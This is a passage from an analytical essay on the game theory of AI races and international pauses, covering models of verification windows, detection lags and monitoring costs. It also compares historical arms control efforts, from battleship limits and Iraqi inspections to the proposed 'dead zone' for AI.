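In this model, a pausing state keeps developing superintelligence but takes full precautions, so a pause is not a ban in the ordinary sense. The leader still wins 62 percent of the time while it pauses, and one of the two states always gets superintelligence in the end. If the leader stopped completely, the laggard would be certain to win, as Vinge said, although it would no longer have any reason to hurry. Abraham and colleagues' baseline pace is not a ban either, so both models are better evidence about agreements to slow down and take care than about a ban meant to last.

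The thresholds also depend heavily on the numbers that go in. The table shows what happens at parity when one of them changes.

| Change to the example | Each state can pause if its rival does | Each state pauses regardless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | *C* above 1.59 | *C* above 8.86 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7 instead of 1 | *C* above 0.81 | *C* above 5.91 |
| Uncertainty of 0.2 instead of 0.1 | *C* above 0.76 | *C* above 2.16 |
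| Catastrophe risk of 5 percent instead of 15 | *C* above 2.93 | *C* above 5.16 |

Anything that makes victory less valuable or more dependent on luck favours restraint. A lower risk from racing makes an agreement harder to reach, but it also lowers the threshold at which each state would pause on its own. In this model a smaller risk comes with a smaller gain in speed, so a state that pauses while its rival races gives up less.

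In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, unlike the one by Roussel and colleagues, a state never pauses while its rival races, because the two models make different assumptions about the danger. In the RAND model, both countries suffer the full harm as soon as either accelerates. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel and colleagues, makes the danger depend on how careful the winner was, so a careful state reduces the risk whenever it wins. The RAND assumption suits a danger such as war, which one state could set off by racing alone, while Roussel and colleagues' assumption suits the loss of control over a single machine.

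### Shared benefits

Ordinary productivity gains need separate treatment because they reverse the sign of *c*. Abraham and colleagues mention this possibility in an appendix and reasonably call it implausible for the risks of AGI, but it describes much economic automation rather well. In the earlier example with *A* = 10 and *B* = 5, suppose that acceleration brings each country a benefit of 3 instead of a cost. Each gets 7.5 if both hold back and 10.5 if both accelerate. Both accelerate, and each ends up better off than if both had held back.

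There is no dilemma here for a ban to solve. If two countries in this position never ban a technology, it is because neither wanted a ban, not because competition defeated one. The spread of a useful and fairly harmless machine is therefore poor evidence for Vinge's claim, even if the countries compete fiercely over it.

Economic automation can still create a prisoner's dilemma if the harm is large enough. For example, a country that automates alone might take 3 units of trade from its rival and suffer 1 unit of unemployment at home, for a net gain of 2. If both automate, the trade gains cancel out and each is left with −1. Both would prefer mutual restraint, which is worth 0, but each has an incentive to automate. If automation also gives each country that adopts it 2 units of extra output, automating together is worth 1 to each. Both then prefer it to mutual restraint, so there is no reason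 for a ban.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a gloomier result for the United States and China. In its single-round game, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the two countries sabotage each other because each gains by holding the other back. Conditions for cooperation could emerge once the model includes accumulating risks that threaten both countries and that neither can escape by winning.

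### Beliefs, factions and more players

Each government acts on its own estimate of *C*. Suppose two states are at parity in the worked example, and one thinks *C* is 5 while the other thinks it is 1. The less worried state races whatever its rival does. The more worried state expects this and races too, because 5 is below 8.86. If it thought *C* was 10, it would pause and let its rival race. An international ban therefore needs both governments to be worried, no matter how worried one of them is.

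Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of the danger are rising. They cite the March 2023 open letter in which more than 30,000 people called for a six-month pause, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. These events show growing concern, but signing a declaration requires very little of a government. The model also measures *C* relative to the value of winning. A government that comes to believe AI will be extremely powerful may raise its estimates of the danger and of the value of winning together, which would leave *C* unchanged.

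Two of the seven authors also have a stake in the answer, because they belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter and called in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence. Dung is a co-author too, so the paper isn't fully independent of *Against racing to AGI*. The formulas can be checked by hand and are correct, but their correctness doesn't support any particular value of *C*.

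These models of rivalry between states all treat each state as a single person with one set of preferences, so they leave out the effects of domestic politics. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that American presidents face an election every four years and may choose a policy that helps their party now but harms the country later. Conversely, voters or officials could impose a pause that a purely strategic government would reject.

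Adding players usually makes restraint harder. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the safety level falls in proportion to the number of teams when nobody knows anyone's capability. The one exception they found is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Extra teams then make the race safer, because the winner is likely to be a strong team that did not need to take risks.

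Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would shrink the range in which a pause is stable, though they did not model this. A rough calculation supports them. At parity with *C* = 2, a state needed to be 79 percent sure that its one rival would pause. If it had three rivals that decided independently, and any one of them racing was as bad as the single rival racing, it would need to be about 92 percent sure of each.

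## Models with time and monitoring: how long an agreement can last

In a one-time prisoner's dilemma, a state does better to automate whatever its rival does. But governments usually choose again the next year, and by then each knows something about what the other did. A state that cheats may gain at first but lose once its rival responds. Whether the loss outweighs the gain depends heavily on how soon the rival finds out.

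### The threat of retaliation

Suppose two states play a prisoner's dilemma in every period, with no known final period. Each gets 3 when both hold back and 1 when both automate. A state that automates while its rival holds back gets 5. Both follow a grim trigger strategy, which means that each holds back until it catches the other automating, then automates forever.

The discount factor, δ, measures how much a state cares about the future. It lies between 0 and 1 and is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. Holding back forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). If the rival sees cheating after one period, cheating is worth 5 at first and 1 in every later period, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both values by 1 − δ gives 3 for holding back and 5 − 4δ for cheating, so the state holds back if δ is at least 0.5.

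If the rival needs *k* periods to notice, the cheating state gets 5 in each. Cheating is then worth 5 − 4δ*ᵏ* on the same scale, and the state holds back only if δ*ᵏ* is at least 0.5. The table shows the lowest discount factor that sustains restraint for two rewards for cheating.

| Periods before the rival sees cheating | Cheating pays 5 | Cheating pays 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
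| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

Detecting cheating after four periods instead of one raises the patience needed to sustain an agreement as much as increasing the reward for cheating from 5 to about 13.6. Negotiators can rarely change how valuable a weapon is, but they may be able to help each side learn sooner what the other is building.

Economists use the same reasoning to explain how companies keep prices high without a formal cartel. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a 2003 report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, relates the discount factor to the interest rate *R* by δ = 1/(1 + *R*). If a period is a year, the discount factor of 0.84 needed when detection takes four years corresponds to an interest rate of 19 percent. Most governments borrow at much lower rates, so a government that valued the future as its lenders do could keep the agreement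 even if detection took that long. Its leaders may be less patient. A president who has a 25 percent chance of losing office each year, and who doesn't care what happens afterwards, has a discount factor of at most 0.75. A factor of 0.75 is enough if the rival detects cheating within two years, but not if it takes three.

Ivaldi and colleagues add that retaliation deters only if the injured party would want to carry it out. In the prisoner's dilemma it would, because automating is the best reply to a rival that automates. They also find that agreements are harder to sustain with more participants. In their basic example of companies sharing a market equally, adding a third company raises the necessary discount factor from 0.5 to 0.67, because each company has a smaller share to protect and more customers to win from the others. Automating in every period is still an equilibrium however patient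 the two states are, so the theory does not predict that restraint will emerge.

The argument also assumes that the injured state can retaliate later. If both states knew which period was the last, neither would have a reason to comply in it, so neither would have a reason to comply in the period before, and so on back to the start. A breakout that gave one state a decisive advantage would have a similar effect, because the other could no longer punish it. Under a grim trigger, a single false alarm would also end the agreement for good.

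### Developers who share a danger

A shared danger gives states or companies a reason for restraint other than the threat of punishment. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI developers that can each change their speed at any moment, from 0 to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. When the more capable developer's technology is ahead of safety research, both developers risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. The model is about companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

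The developers can race at full speed or pace themselves, meaning they advance together exactly as fast as safety does. Each developer's profits grow with its own progress and shrink with its rival's. In one of the paper's examples, each unit of a developer's own progress adds 2 to the growth of its profits, each unit of its rival's progress subtracts 1, and safety advances at half the maximum speed. Suppose, for simplicity, that the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety.

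| Hazard | What the developers can do in equilibrium |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | Race |
| 0.5 to 1 | Race or pace |
| Above 1 | Pace |

If both developers race instead of pacing, each moves 0.5 faster. Each unit of equal progress adds 2 − 1 = 1 to the growth of profits, so racing adds 0.5. A hazard below 0.5 is too small to cancel this gain, so an agreement to pace would leave both developers with lower profits. The model counts only those profits, so people outside the two companies might still want them to slow down.

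The upper limit concerns a developer whose rival is certain to race. If the developer slows to the speed of safety, it loses 0.5 units of progress and gains nothing from its rival, so its profit growth falls by 0.5 × 2 = 1. If it is in the lead, slowing still avoids the danger until its rival catches up. When the hazard is above 1, that safe interval is worth the loss, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

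Between the two limits, each developer should pace if it expects the other to, as in the trust dilemma. Faster safety research lowers both limits because a developer then gives up less speed by pacing. If safety advances at 0.9 of the maximum speed, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But if pacing starts late, when technology is already far ahead of safety, the leader may race forever even when the danger is high, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

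In the basic model, each developer sees the other's progress immediately. Neither can secretly get ahead by speeding up, so the threat of a race can sustain pacing whenever both prefer pacing to racing. But real AI companies have internal models that outsiders can't see. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag during which progress stays hidden and a developer can build a lead that its rival can't later erase. With the same example values (a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard), their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing survives.

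| Hazard | Longest hidden lag that still allows pacing |
| --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

The units of time are arbitrary, so only the comparison matters. Almost any secrecy destroys pacing when the danger is just large enough to make it worthwhile. Developers can tolerate more secrecy as the danger grows, because a developer that cheats also suffers from the race that follows. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies could shorten the lag.

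A developer may also have trouble proving that it has stopped. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine what makes such an agreement hard, using a model in which a developer that stops can't start again and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay.

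Two developers who would both rather stop can still race until disaster strikes if each is slow to learn that the other has stopped. Whoever stops first loses ground while the other continues unaware, and the danger continues too. In one example, the discount rate is 10 percent a year and the hazard rate is 1 a year, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster in the first year of racing. Endless racing is then an equilibrium only if a developer takes more than 15 years on average to learn that the other has stopped. With a hazard rate of 0.6, the threshold falls to seven years. These thresholds leave a lot of room for slow detection, but they assume extreme dangers and two developers who know each other to be rational.

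Without that confidence, a partial improvement in monitoring can make things worse. Suppose each developer thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. If news of what the rival is doing takes longer than about 2.3 years to arrive, they can still both stop on an agreed date. If news arrives faster, each would rather keep going until it has confirmation that the other has stopped, so the plan fails. Stopping first and waiting for a rational rival to follow becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about seven months. A treaty that improved monitoring only partway could therefore undo an informal understanding without replacing it, although this result depends on very low trust.

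### How long a leader can stop alone

Vinge warned that someone else will get the technology first, without saying how long that would take. Gan (2026) gives a figure in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The leading country in his model has AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, and at full speed it is 18 months away from AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A second country is six months behind. If the leader stops, the second country needs 12 months to catch up.

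Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower advances partly by copying, and less remains to copy as the gap closes. Let *u* be the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If its own research continues at a constant speed, the follower catches up in (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*)/*u* times its original lag. A follower that gets four fifths of its progress from copying has *u* = 4 and needs about twice its original lag to catch up.

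The 12 months is an assumption that Gan took, along with the six-month lag, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan calculated that these two figures imply that copying accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. If the follower relied on its own research alone, it would need only six months.

On these assumptions, displacing the leader takes a year, which the leader can use for safety research. In the model, racing at full speed carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months, the chance falls to 29 percent, almost as low as the 27 percent when both countries pause for that long. A leader that slows down instead of pausing can stay ahead while using only about 0.9 percent of its computing power to make its AI more capable, compared with 50 percent at full speed. Its lead may, however, shrink to almost nothing.

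An agreement is valuable mainly because it can last longer. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7 percent, and a pause of 36 months lowers it to 2.3 percent. These figures assume that the first country to finish also removes the danger from the other country's programme. If it doesn't, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent, because the follower's programme continues with weaker safety research.

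### Why the response window shrinks

A joint pause lasts only if each country has time to respond to a breakout by the other. In Gan's example, this response window starts at 12 months, the time a cheating follower needs to catch up with a leader that keeps to the pause. The window then shrinks because both countries keep installing computers, even though the gap between their AI systems stays the same.

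Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After a two-year pause, a secret programme would have 16 times the original computing power and could do research four times as fast. Copying would not speed up, so the time needed to catch up would fall only by about half, from 12 months to 5.74. If the agreement also froze the number of chips, catching up would still take 12 months.

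A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring. In the example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that breaks out gets 3.2 if the other fails to respond in time, but only 1 if it is caught in time, because a race follows. If the chance of being caught in time is *p*, breaking out yields 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average, which is no more than 2.5 once *p* reaches 32 percent. Monitoring has to provide that 32 percent chance within the time left in the window.

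Monitoring also costs money, and no country will spend more on monitoring than the 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 it gains from the agreement.

| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. After that, adequate monitoring is still possible, but each country would rather race than pay for it. The next table shows how far that date moves when one term changes.

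| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would keep the agreement |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same amount of safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting after an alarm takes one month | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

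Matched safety research makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, so both countries will give up more to preserve it and have less reason to cheat. With monitoring at half the cost, the agreement is still holding at month 31.8, when the model stops applying. The planned pause lasts 36 months, so a follower that cheated at that point would not have time to catch up before the leader's scheduled restart.

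Agreements are harder to sustain between rivals of similar strength. A follower with the leader's computing power needs only 4.4 months to make up a six-month lag, which is too short for any agreement at the normal cost of monitoring. Halving that cost makes an agreement possible, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months. If the countries are also equal in capability, the outcome depends on how large a lead is decisive. No agreement is possible if six months is enough, but one can last until month 12.4 if a 12-month lead is needed.

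All these dates follow from assumed scenarios. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and says that no evidence guides the values he gave to survival and to control over the technology. The agreement game also assumes a milder danger than his own simulation of the race. With the simulated danger, the leader would at first rather let the follower win than join a race that would probably kill everyone, so its threat to restart would not be believable and monitoring would deter nobody. Safety research during the pause would eventually make a race less deadly and the threat believable, so the agreement would work only between months 6.1 and 10.4. When he lowers the simulated risk of full-speed development from 75 to 25 percent, the agreement is worth so little that it lasts only until month 0.1.

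The model also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the beginning overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still finishes first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain no decisive advantage by cheating.

Monitoring that deters a government weighing the risks of cheating would also usually fail to stop one determined to cheat anyway. In the example, a breakout has a 32 percent chance of being caught in time, so it succeeds 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost more than three times what either country gains from the agreement. The example also leaves out false alarms and the danger that inspectors will learn military secrets. On the other hand, it covers only one round of decisions, and countries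 that expected to renew the agreement many times would have more to lose by cheating.

For a five-year pause like the one the AI Futures Project proposes in Plan A, the direction of these results is more useful than the dates. Monitoring that is enough in the first year may not be enough in the third, even if both countries comply fully. Negotiators would have to tighten monitoring on a schedule, limit the growth of computing power, or plan an earlier restart.

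### If the prize carries no shared disaster

Most military and economic automation does not threaten to destroy the country that adopts it. Without that threat, the agreement in Gan's example is harder to sustain. If every risk of catastrophe is set to zero, a country gets 2.8 if both pause, 2.2 if both race, and 4.2 if it breaks out successfully. The pause still saves money on development, but its advantage over racing falls from 1.5 to 0.6, while the extra reward for cheating doubles from 0.7 to 1.4. To deter cheating, the chance of catching it in time must rise from 32 to 70 percent.

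At the same monitoring cost, the countries would need a response window of about 54 months instead of 6.89, but they have only 12. Monitoring would have to cost less than a quarter as much for the agreement to begin. This supports Vinge's claim for any technology that offers a quick and decisive advantage without endangering its owner.

Many ordinary advantages, however, build up slowly, like the gap between two economies growing at different rates. When an advantage takes many years to become decisive, even a 54-month window may be available.

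Whether an agreement can last also depends on whether the two countries gain or lose when both automate. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, racing is the only outcome once the danger of catastrophe is removed, because Fudenberg and Koh assume in most of the paper that equal progress raises both developers' profits. This resembles much economic automation, where neither side wants a ban. Their more general result about retaliation also covers cases in which equal progress makes both sides worse off, as when each side's new weapons cancel out the other's. In those cases, the threat of a renewed race can sustain restraint even without the danger of catastrophe, if each side immediately sees what the other is doing.

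## Comparison across technologies: which weapons states have managed to limit

Gan's model treats monitoring mainly as an expense, but it is also a danger to a government that fears attack. Inspectors who look closely enough to prove compliance may learn how to defeat the country they are inspecting. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this danger is the main obstacle to arms control.

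The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 percent of its output. Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals seldom negotiate the same outcome that arming would bring, which could in principle save them the money. They consider the usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state that means to comply could let its rival check.

### Why states refuse inspectors

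In their model, state B may arm in secret while state A tries to find out. A deal can hold only if monitoring is thorough enough that B expects to lose by cheating, but reveals so little about B's other defences that A would rather keep the deal than attack or out-arm B.

Suppose state A needs at least a 40 percent chance each year of catching a secret programme in state B. If B can safely allow inspections that give A up to a 60 percent chance, any level between 40 and 60 percent will work. If inspections endanger B once the chance exceeds 30 percent, no level will work, although both states would gain from a deal. A deal is then possible only if A's own spies and satellites already provide the 40 percent chance.

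As in Gan's model, A needs closer monitoring when cheating is faster or more rewarding. A complete ban is also harder to verify than a ceiling. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few bombs hidden by a rival matter much less to a state that has a hundred of its own.

If inspections revealed nothing except whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model, however decisive the weapon. With good enough inspections, A would spot cheating at once and could respond as quickly as it could have without the deal, so it would lose nothing by signing. This is a problem for the simplest form of Vinge's claim, because a compelling advantage can defeat an agreement only if something also prevents the parties from watching each other closely.

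Their clearest case is Iraq between the Gulf War of 1991 and the American invasion of 2003. The United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence couldn't confirm the suspension. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear work before the war, and much of its biological programme became known only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

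Inspectors therefore had to visit every place that might hide weapons. These included the palaces where Saddam lived and the premises of the Special Security Office, whose job was both to conceal the weapons programmes and to protect him. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, those present discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved sites connected to Saddam's security. Senior officials in Washington took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

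Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted inspections and there would have been no war. The recordings support the claim about inspections fairly well. The claim about war assumes that the United States mainly wanted disarmament, which is doubtful because it was already backing coups. Iraq had also lost a war and was under sanctions, so its position differed from that of two rivals agreeing to restrain themselves. Even so, the case is a good reason not to treat a refusal to admit inspectors as proof of cheating.

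Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in the arms talks held between the world wars and during the Cold War. They calculate that the three arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The share of spending that better inspections could have prevented may be much smaller.

### Twenty-four technologies compared

Vaynman then worked with another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, to find out which technologies make the trade-off worst. Their paper, *Dual Use Deception* (2023), compares 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons since the industrial revolution. Five changed so much over time that each counts as two episodes, for a total of 29.

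Vaynman and Volpe scored each episode as high or low on two properties. One is distinguishability, which is how easily outsiders can tell the military form of a technology from its civilian form. To score it, they considered whether the two forms look different, whether they come from separate development and production processes, whether users deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. When these signs conflicted, Vaynman and Volpe judged which mattered most.

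Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy. It depends on how many uses the technology has and how cheaply users can add more of it. Vaynman and Volpe scored military and civilian integration separately. Artillery, for example, scores high on military integration but low on civilian integration, because it has few civilian uses besides avalanche control.

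Inspectors must look more closely to have the same chance of catching a violation when distinguishability is low, and closer inspection reveals more about other weapons and industries when integration is high. A technology with both problems falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where one side needs more inspection than the other can safely allow. The table counts the episodes in each group that produced some kind of agreement.

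| Distinguishability | Integration | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Low | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970 |
| High | High | 16 | 16 | Warships |
| Low | Low | 6 | 3 | Nuclear technology |
| Low | High (dead zone) | 5 | 1 | Space technology after 1970 |

*Long-range rockets.* In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still stood on open launch pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

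Vaynman and Volpe attribute this success to the change in the rockets, and cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that described the two designs becoming less alike. Coe and Vaynman had attributed it to better spy satellites. Both changes happened within a few years of each other, so we can't tell from this case alone which mattered more.

*Warships.* The naval powers limited battleships between the wars without inspections. Battleships took years to build and had heavy guns and thick armour that merchant ships lacked, so foreign spies could count them. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly because the inspectors would have discovered how few supplies it had, and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

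A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so outsiders can't tell its purpose without going inside. States have nevertheless accepted inspections, because inspectors at a nuclear site learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use inspectors to steal nuclear know-how, but raised no wider security concern.

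*Space technology.* A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. The Reagan administration warned in a 1984 report that inspections could disclose information about other satellites and create an unacceptable risk. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed. The same two governments signed an agreement on missiles in June 1979, so their hostility can't fully explain the failure.

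### How far to trust the pattern

The evidence that distinguishability matters is strong. All 18 episodes with easily distinguished weapons produced an agreement, compared with four of the other 11. If the 22 agreements had fallen at random among the 29 episodes, a split this uneven would occur about once in 4,700 tries. That figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence because the episodes are not independent. A single treaty can count several times, as the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe does for aircraft and armoured vehicles.

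The evidence for the dead zone is much weaker. Among the 11 technologies that are hard to distinguish, three of the six with low integration have an agreement, compared with one of the five with high integration. If the four agreements were distributed at random among the 11, the dead zone would have one or none about 35 percent of the time.

Chemical weapons and modern biological weapons have identical scores (low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration), but Vaynman and Volpe put only biological weapons in the dead zone. The placements fit what happened, since the chemical treaty has intrusive inspections and the biological one has no verification system. If chemical weapons were also in the dead zone, however, two of its six episodes would have an agreement, compared with two of five outside it, and the difference would almost disappear.

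Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for their theory and none as evidence against it. They assigned the scores and also judged the fit, so an independent recoding would be a useful test. Integration may still explain what kind of inspections states accept, even if it barely helps predict whether they sign an agreement.

The absence of an agreement is also weak evidence for the theory if no state wanted one. The study counts motor vehicles as strong support because states never limited them, but its results list no attempt to do so. In the appendix, Vaynman and Volpe explain that they excluded components, enabling technologies and industrial machinery partly because most of these, including electricity and semiconductors, would have fallen in the dead zone with no agreement and overstated the support for the theory. That reason for exclusion applies to motor vehicles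 as well.

Selection can mislead in the other direction too, because states sign treaties where they already want restraint. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. She mentions the view that such agreements merely reflect what powerful states already want to do, but leaves that debate aside. She explains their timing by uncertainty: a new leader or public unrest makes a country's rivals less sure of its intentions, and a deal with monitoring becomes worth trying. These political changes can happen while the weapons stay the same, so technology can explain only part of the record.

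### Military value and horror

Vinge's claim depends on how useful a weapon is, which neither of Vaynman and Volpe's scores measures. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) put usefulness first in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a Center for a New American Security study. They argue that states want to limit a weapon when its horror outweighs its military value. An agreement then has a better chance if it draws a clear line, armies can obey it in practice, each party can see whether the others comply, and only a few states need to join.

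Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, but they also give their owners an advantage no other weapon can match, and the nuclear powers have kept them. Chemical weapons are less valuable but still useful. The mere threat of gas makes enemy soldiers fight in masks, which restrict their breathing and spoil their aim. Even so, most states have given up using chemical weapons, because of the suffering they cause and the fear that an enemy would reply in kind. States can therefore accept a ban on a moderately useful weapon even while they compete.

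The ban on lasers that permanently blind people required armies to give up less, since they may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth also find that complete bans tend to last better than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. For example, states tried to restrict how submarines and bombers could attack, but abandoned the restrictions during war. An agreement's legal status seems to matter far less than the fear of retaliation.

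These criteria are sensible but hard to test, because Scharre and Lamberth offer no scale for value or horror. They admit it isn't obvious why being blinded by a laser is worse than being killed. Without a scale, an analyst could explain away any ban that lasted, as with Barnett and colleagues' reply about human cloning.

The warship group, which has 16 agreements, also includes aircraft, artillery and machine guns. These are among the most useful weapons ever made, and no major army has given them up. Many of the agreements limit numbers, keep weapons out of certain areas or bind a defeated country. They are good evidence that rivals can limit valuable weapons they can see, but little evidence that rivals can ban them.

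The two studies can also be used to identify different kinds of failure. Vaynman and Volpe record whether states signed an agreement and how they planned to check it, so their data include cases where states never agreed. A treaty that a party later broke would still count as an agreement. Scharre and Lamberth call arms control successful only if it restrains what states do, so their comparison also covers broken treaties and restraint without a treaty. They list anti-satellite weapons as a case in which the superpowers held back informally, although Vaynman and Volpe use the same weapons to illustrate failure.

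Both studies mostly examine one weapon at a time, so they are not well suited to finding cases where states keep a ban but compete in some other way. Vaynman and Volpe's data count the naval limits of the 1920s and 1930s as an agreement, but Coe and Vaynman note that other forms of arming continued. Scharre and Lamberth mention a similar case. An 1899 declaration had banned gas-filled projectiles, and in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters instead.

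### Whether AI belongs in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe predicted in 2023 that efforts to control military AI would face "insurmountable challenges". They developed the argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Software that manages deliveries can also coordinate a swarm of armed drones, and an outsider can't tell which it is doing without seeing the code, the training data and how people use it. That access would expose far more than the forbidden weapon, because AI is spreading through the armed forces and the economy. They therefore reject proposals for an AI inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

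They also expect AI to make other weapons harder to recognise. For example, a warship without a crew needs no living quarters, so an autonomous cargo ship fitted with missiles might look like any other cargo ship.

The proposed remedy is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would make military AI recognisable without limiting it. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special chips or keep them on separate networks. They would audit one another and supply military AI only to countries that followed the same rules. Companies might join to avoid losing customers. American chemical firms accepted the chemical weapons treaty partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

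A watermark identifies only the systems of states that follow the rules, because a state hiding a weapon would leave the mark off. Finding that weapon would require the kind of inspection that Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse. They acknowledge the temptation to cheat and say that a cartel is possible only if secret leads are short and bring limited gains, and if being first to artificial general intelligence does not allow a state to eliminate its rivals. The decisive advantage that Aschenbrenner expects would violate these conditions, so a cartel would not be possible if he is right.

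The prediction about AI also rests more on the theory than on the 29 episodes. Vaynman and Volpe excluded enabling technologies from their data, and they describe AI as one, like electricity. Their appendix scores place semiconductors and high-performance computers in the dead zone, but states had never seriously considered an arms control agreement on either, so those scores have not been tested.

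Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is somewhat more hopeful because he looks at hardware instead of software. Training one of the most capable AI systems takes thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of power and cooling. Outsiders can find a cluster of that size and count what is in it. Daley places these clusters "uneasily between" missiles in silos, which are easy to observe, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

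Counting chips makes detection easier, but disclosure is still dangerous. One cluster may serve a commercial laboratory, an intelligence agency and the armed forces, and records of its use could show a rival how quickly the country can mobilise computing power. Daley thinks better analysis of those records could make an agreement harder to reach. A state that fears what a rival might infer will share less data. That leaves more doubt about its compliance, which opponents of the agreement can use to demand more intrusive checks.

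Computing power is also an imperfect measure of what an AI system can do. Better training methods achieve the same result with fewer chips, and a finished system can do more if it uses more computing power to answer questions. Daley's main example is therefore a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance but remain free to carry them out.

Countable hardware would help most with an agreement that covered every large training run, whatever its purpose. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about motor vehicles in the 1920s and 1930s. If the great powers had banned them all, inspectors would not have had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but every country would have lost the economic value of its cars and lorries. Governments that want to limit AI face the same choice. A ban on military AI alone would preserve the economic benefits,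 but inspectors would have to distinguish military from civilian systems, which is the hardest distinction for them to make. Banning civilian systems too would make the agreement easier to verify, but each government would have to give up much more to join.

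## Historical prohibitions that were evaded, abandoned or redirected

Signed treaties can collapse for many reasons. Competition is a plausible one if the banned weapon offered a real advantage, if cheating was hard to detect, or if a rival gained from the ban or increased its efforts in response.

### Gas and air raids in the First World War

In 1899 a conference at The Hague adopted declarations against three new weapons: gas-filled projectiles, expanding bullets, and projectiles dropped from balloons.

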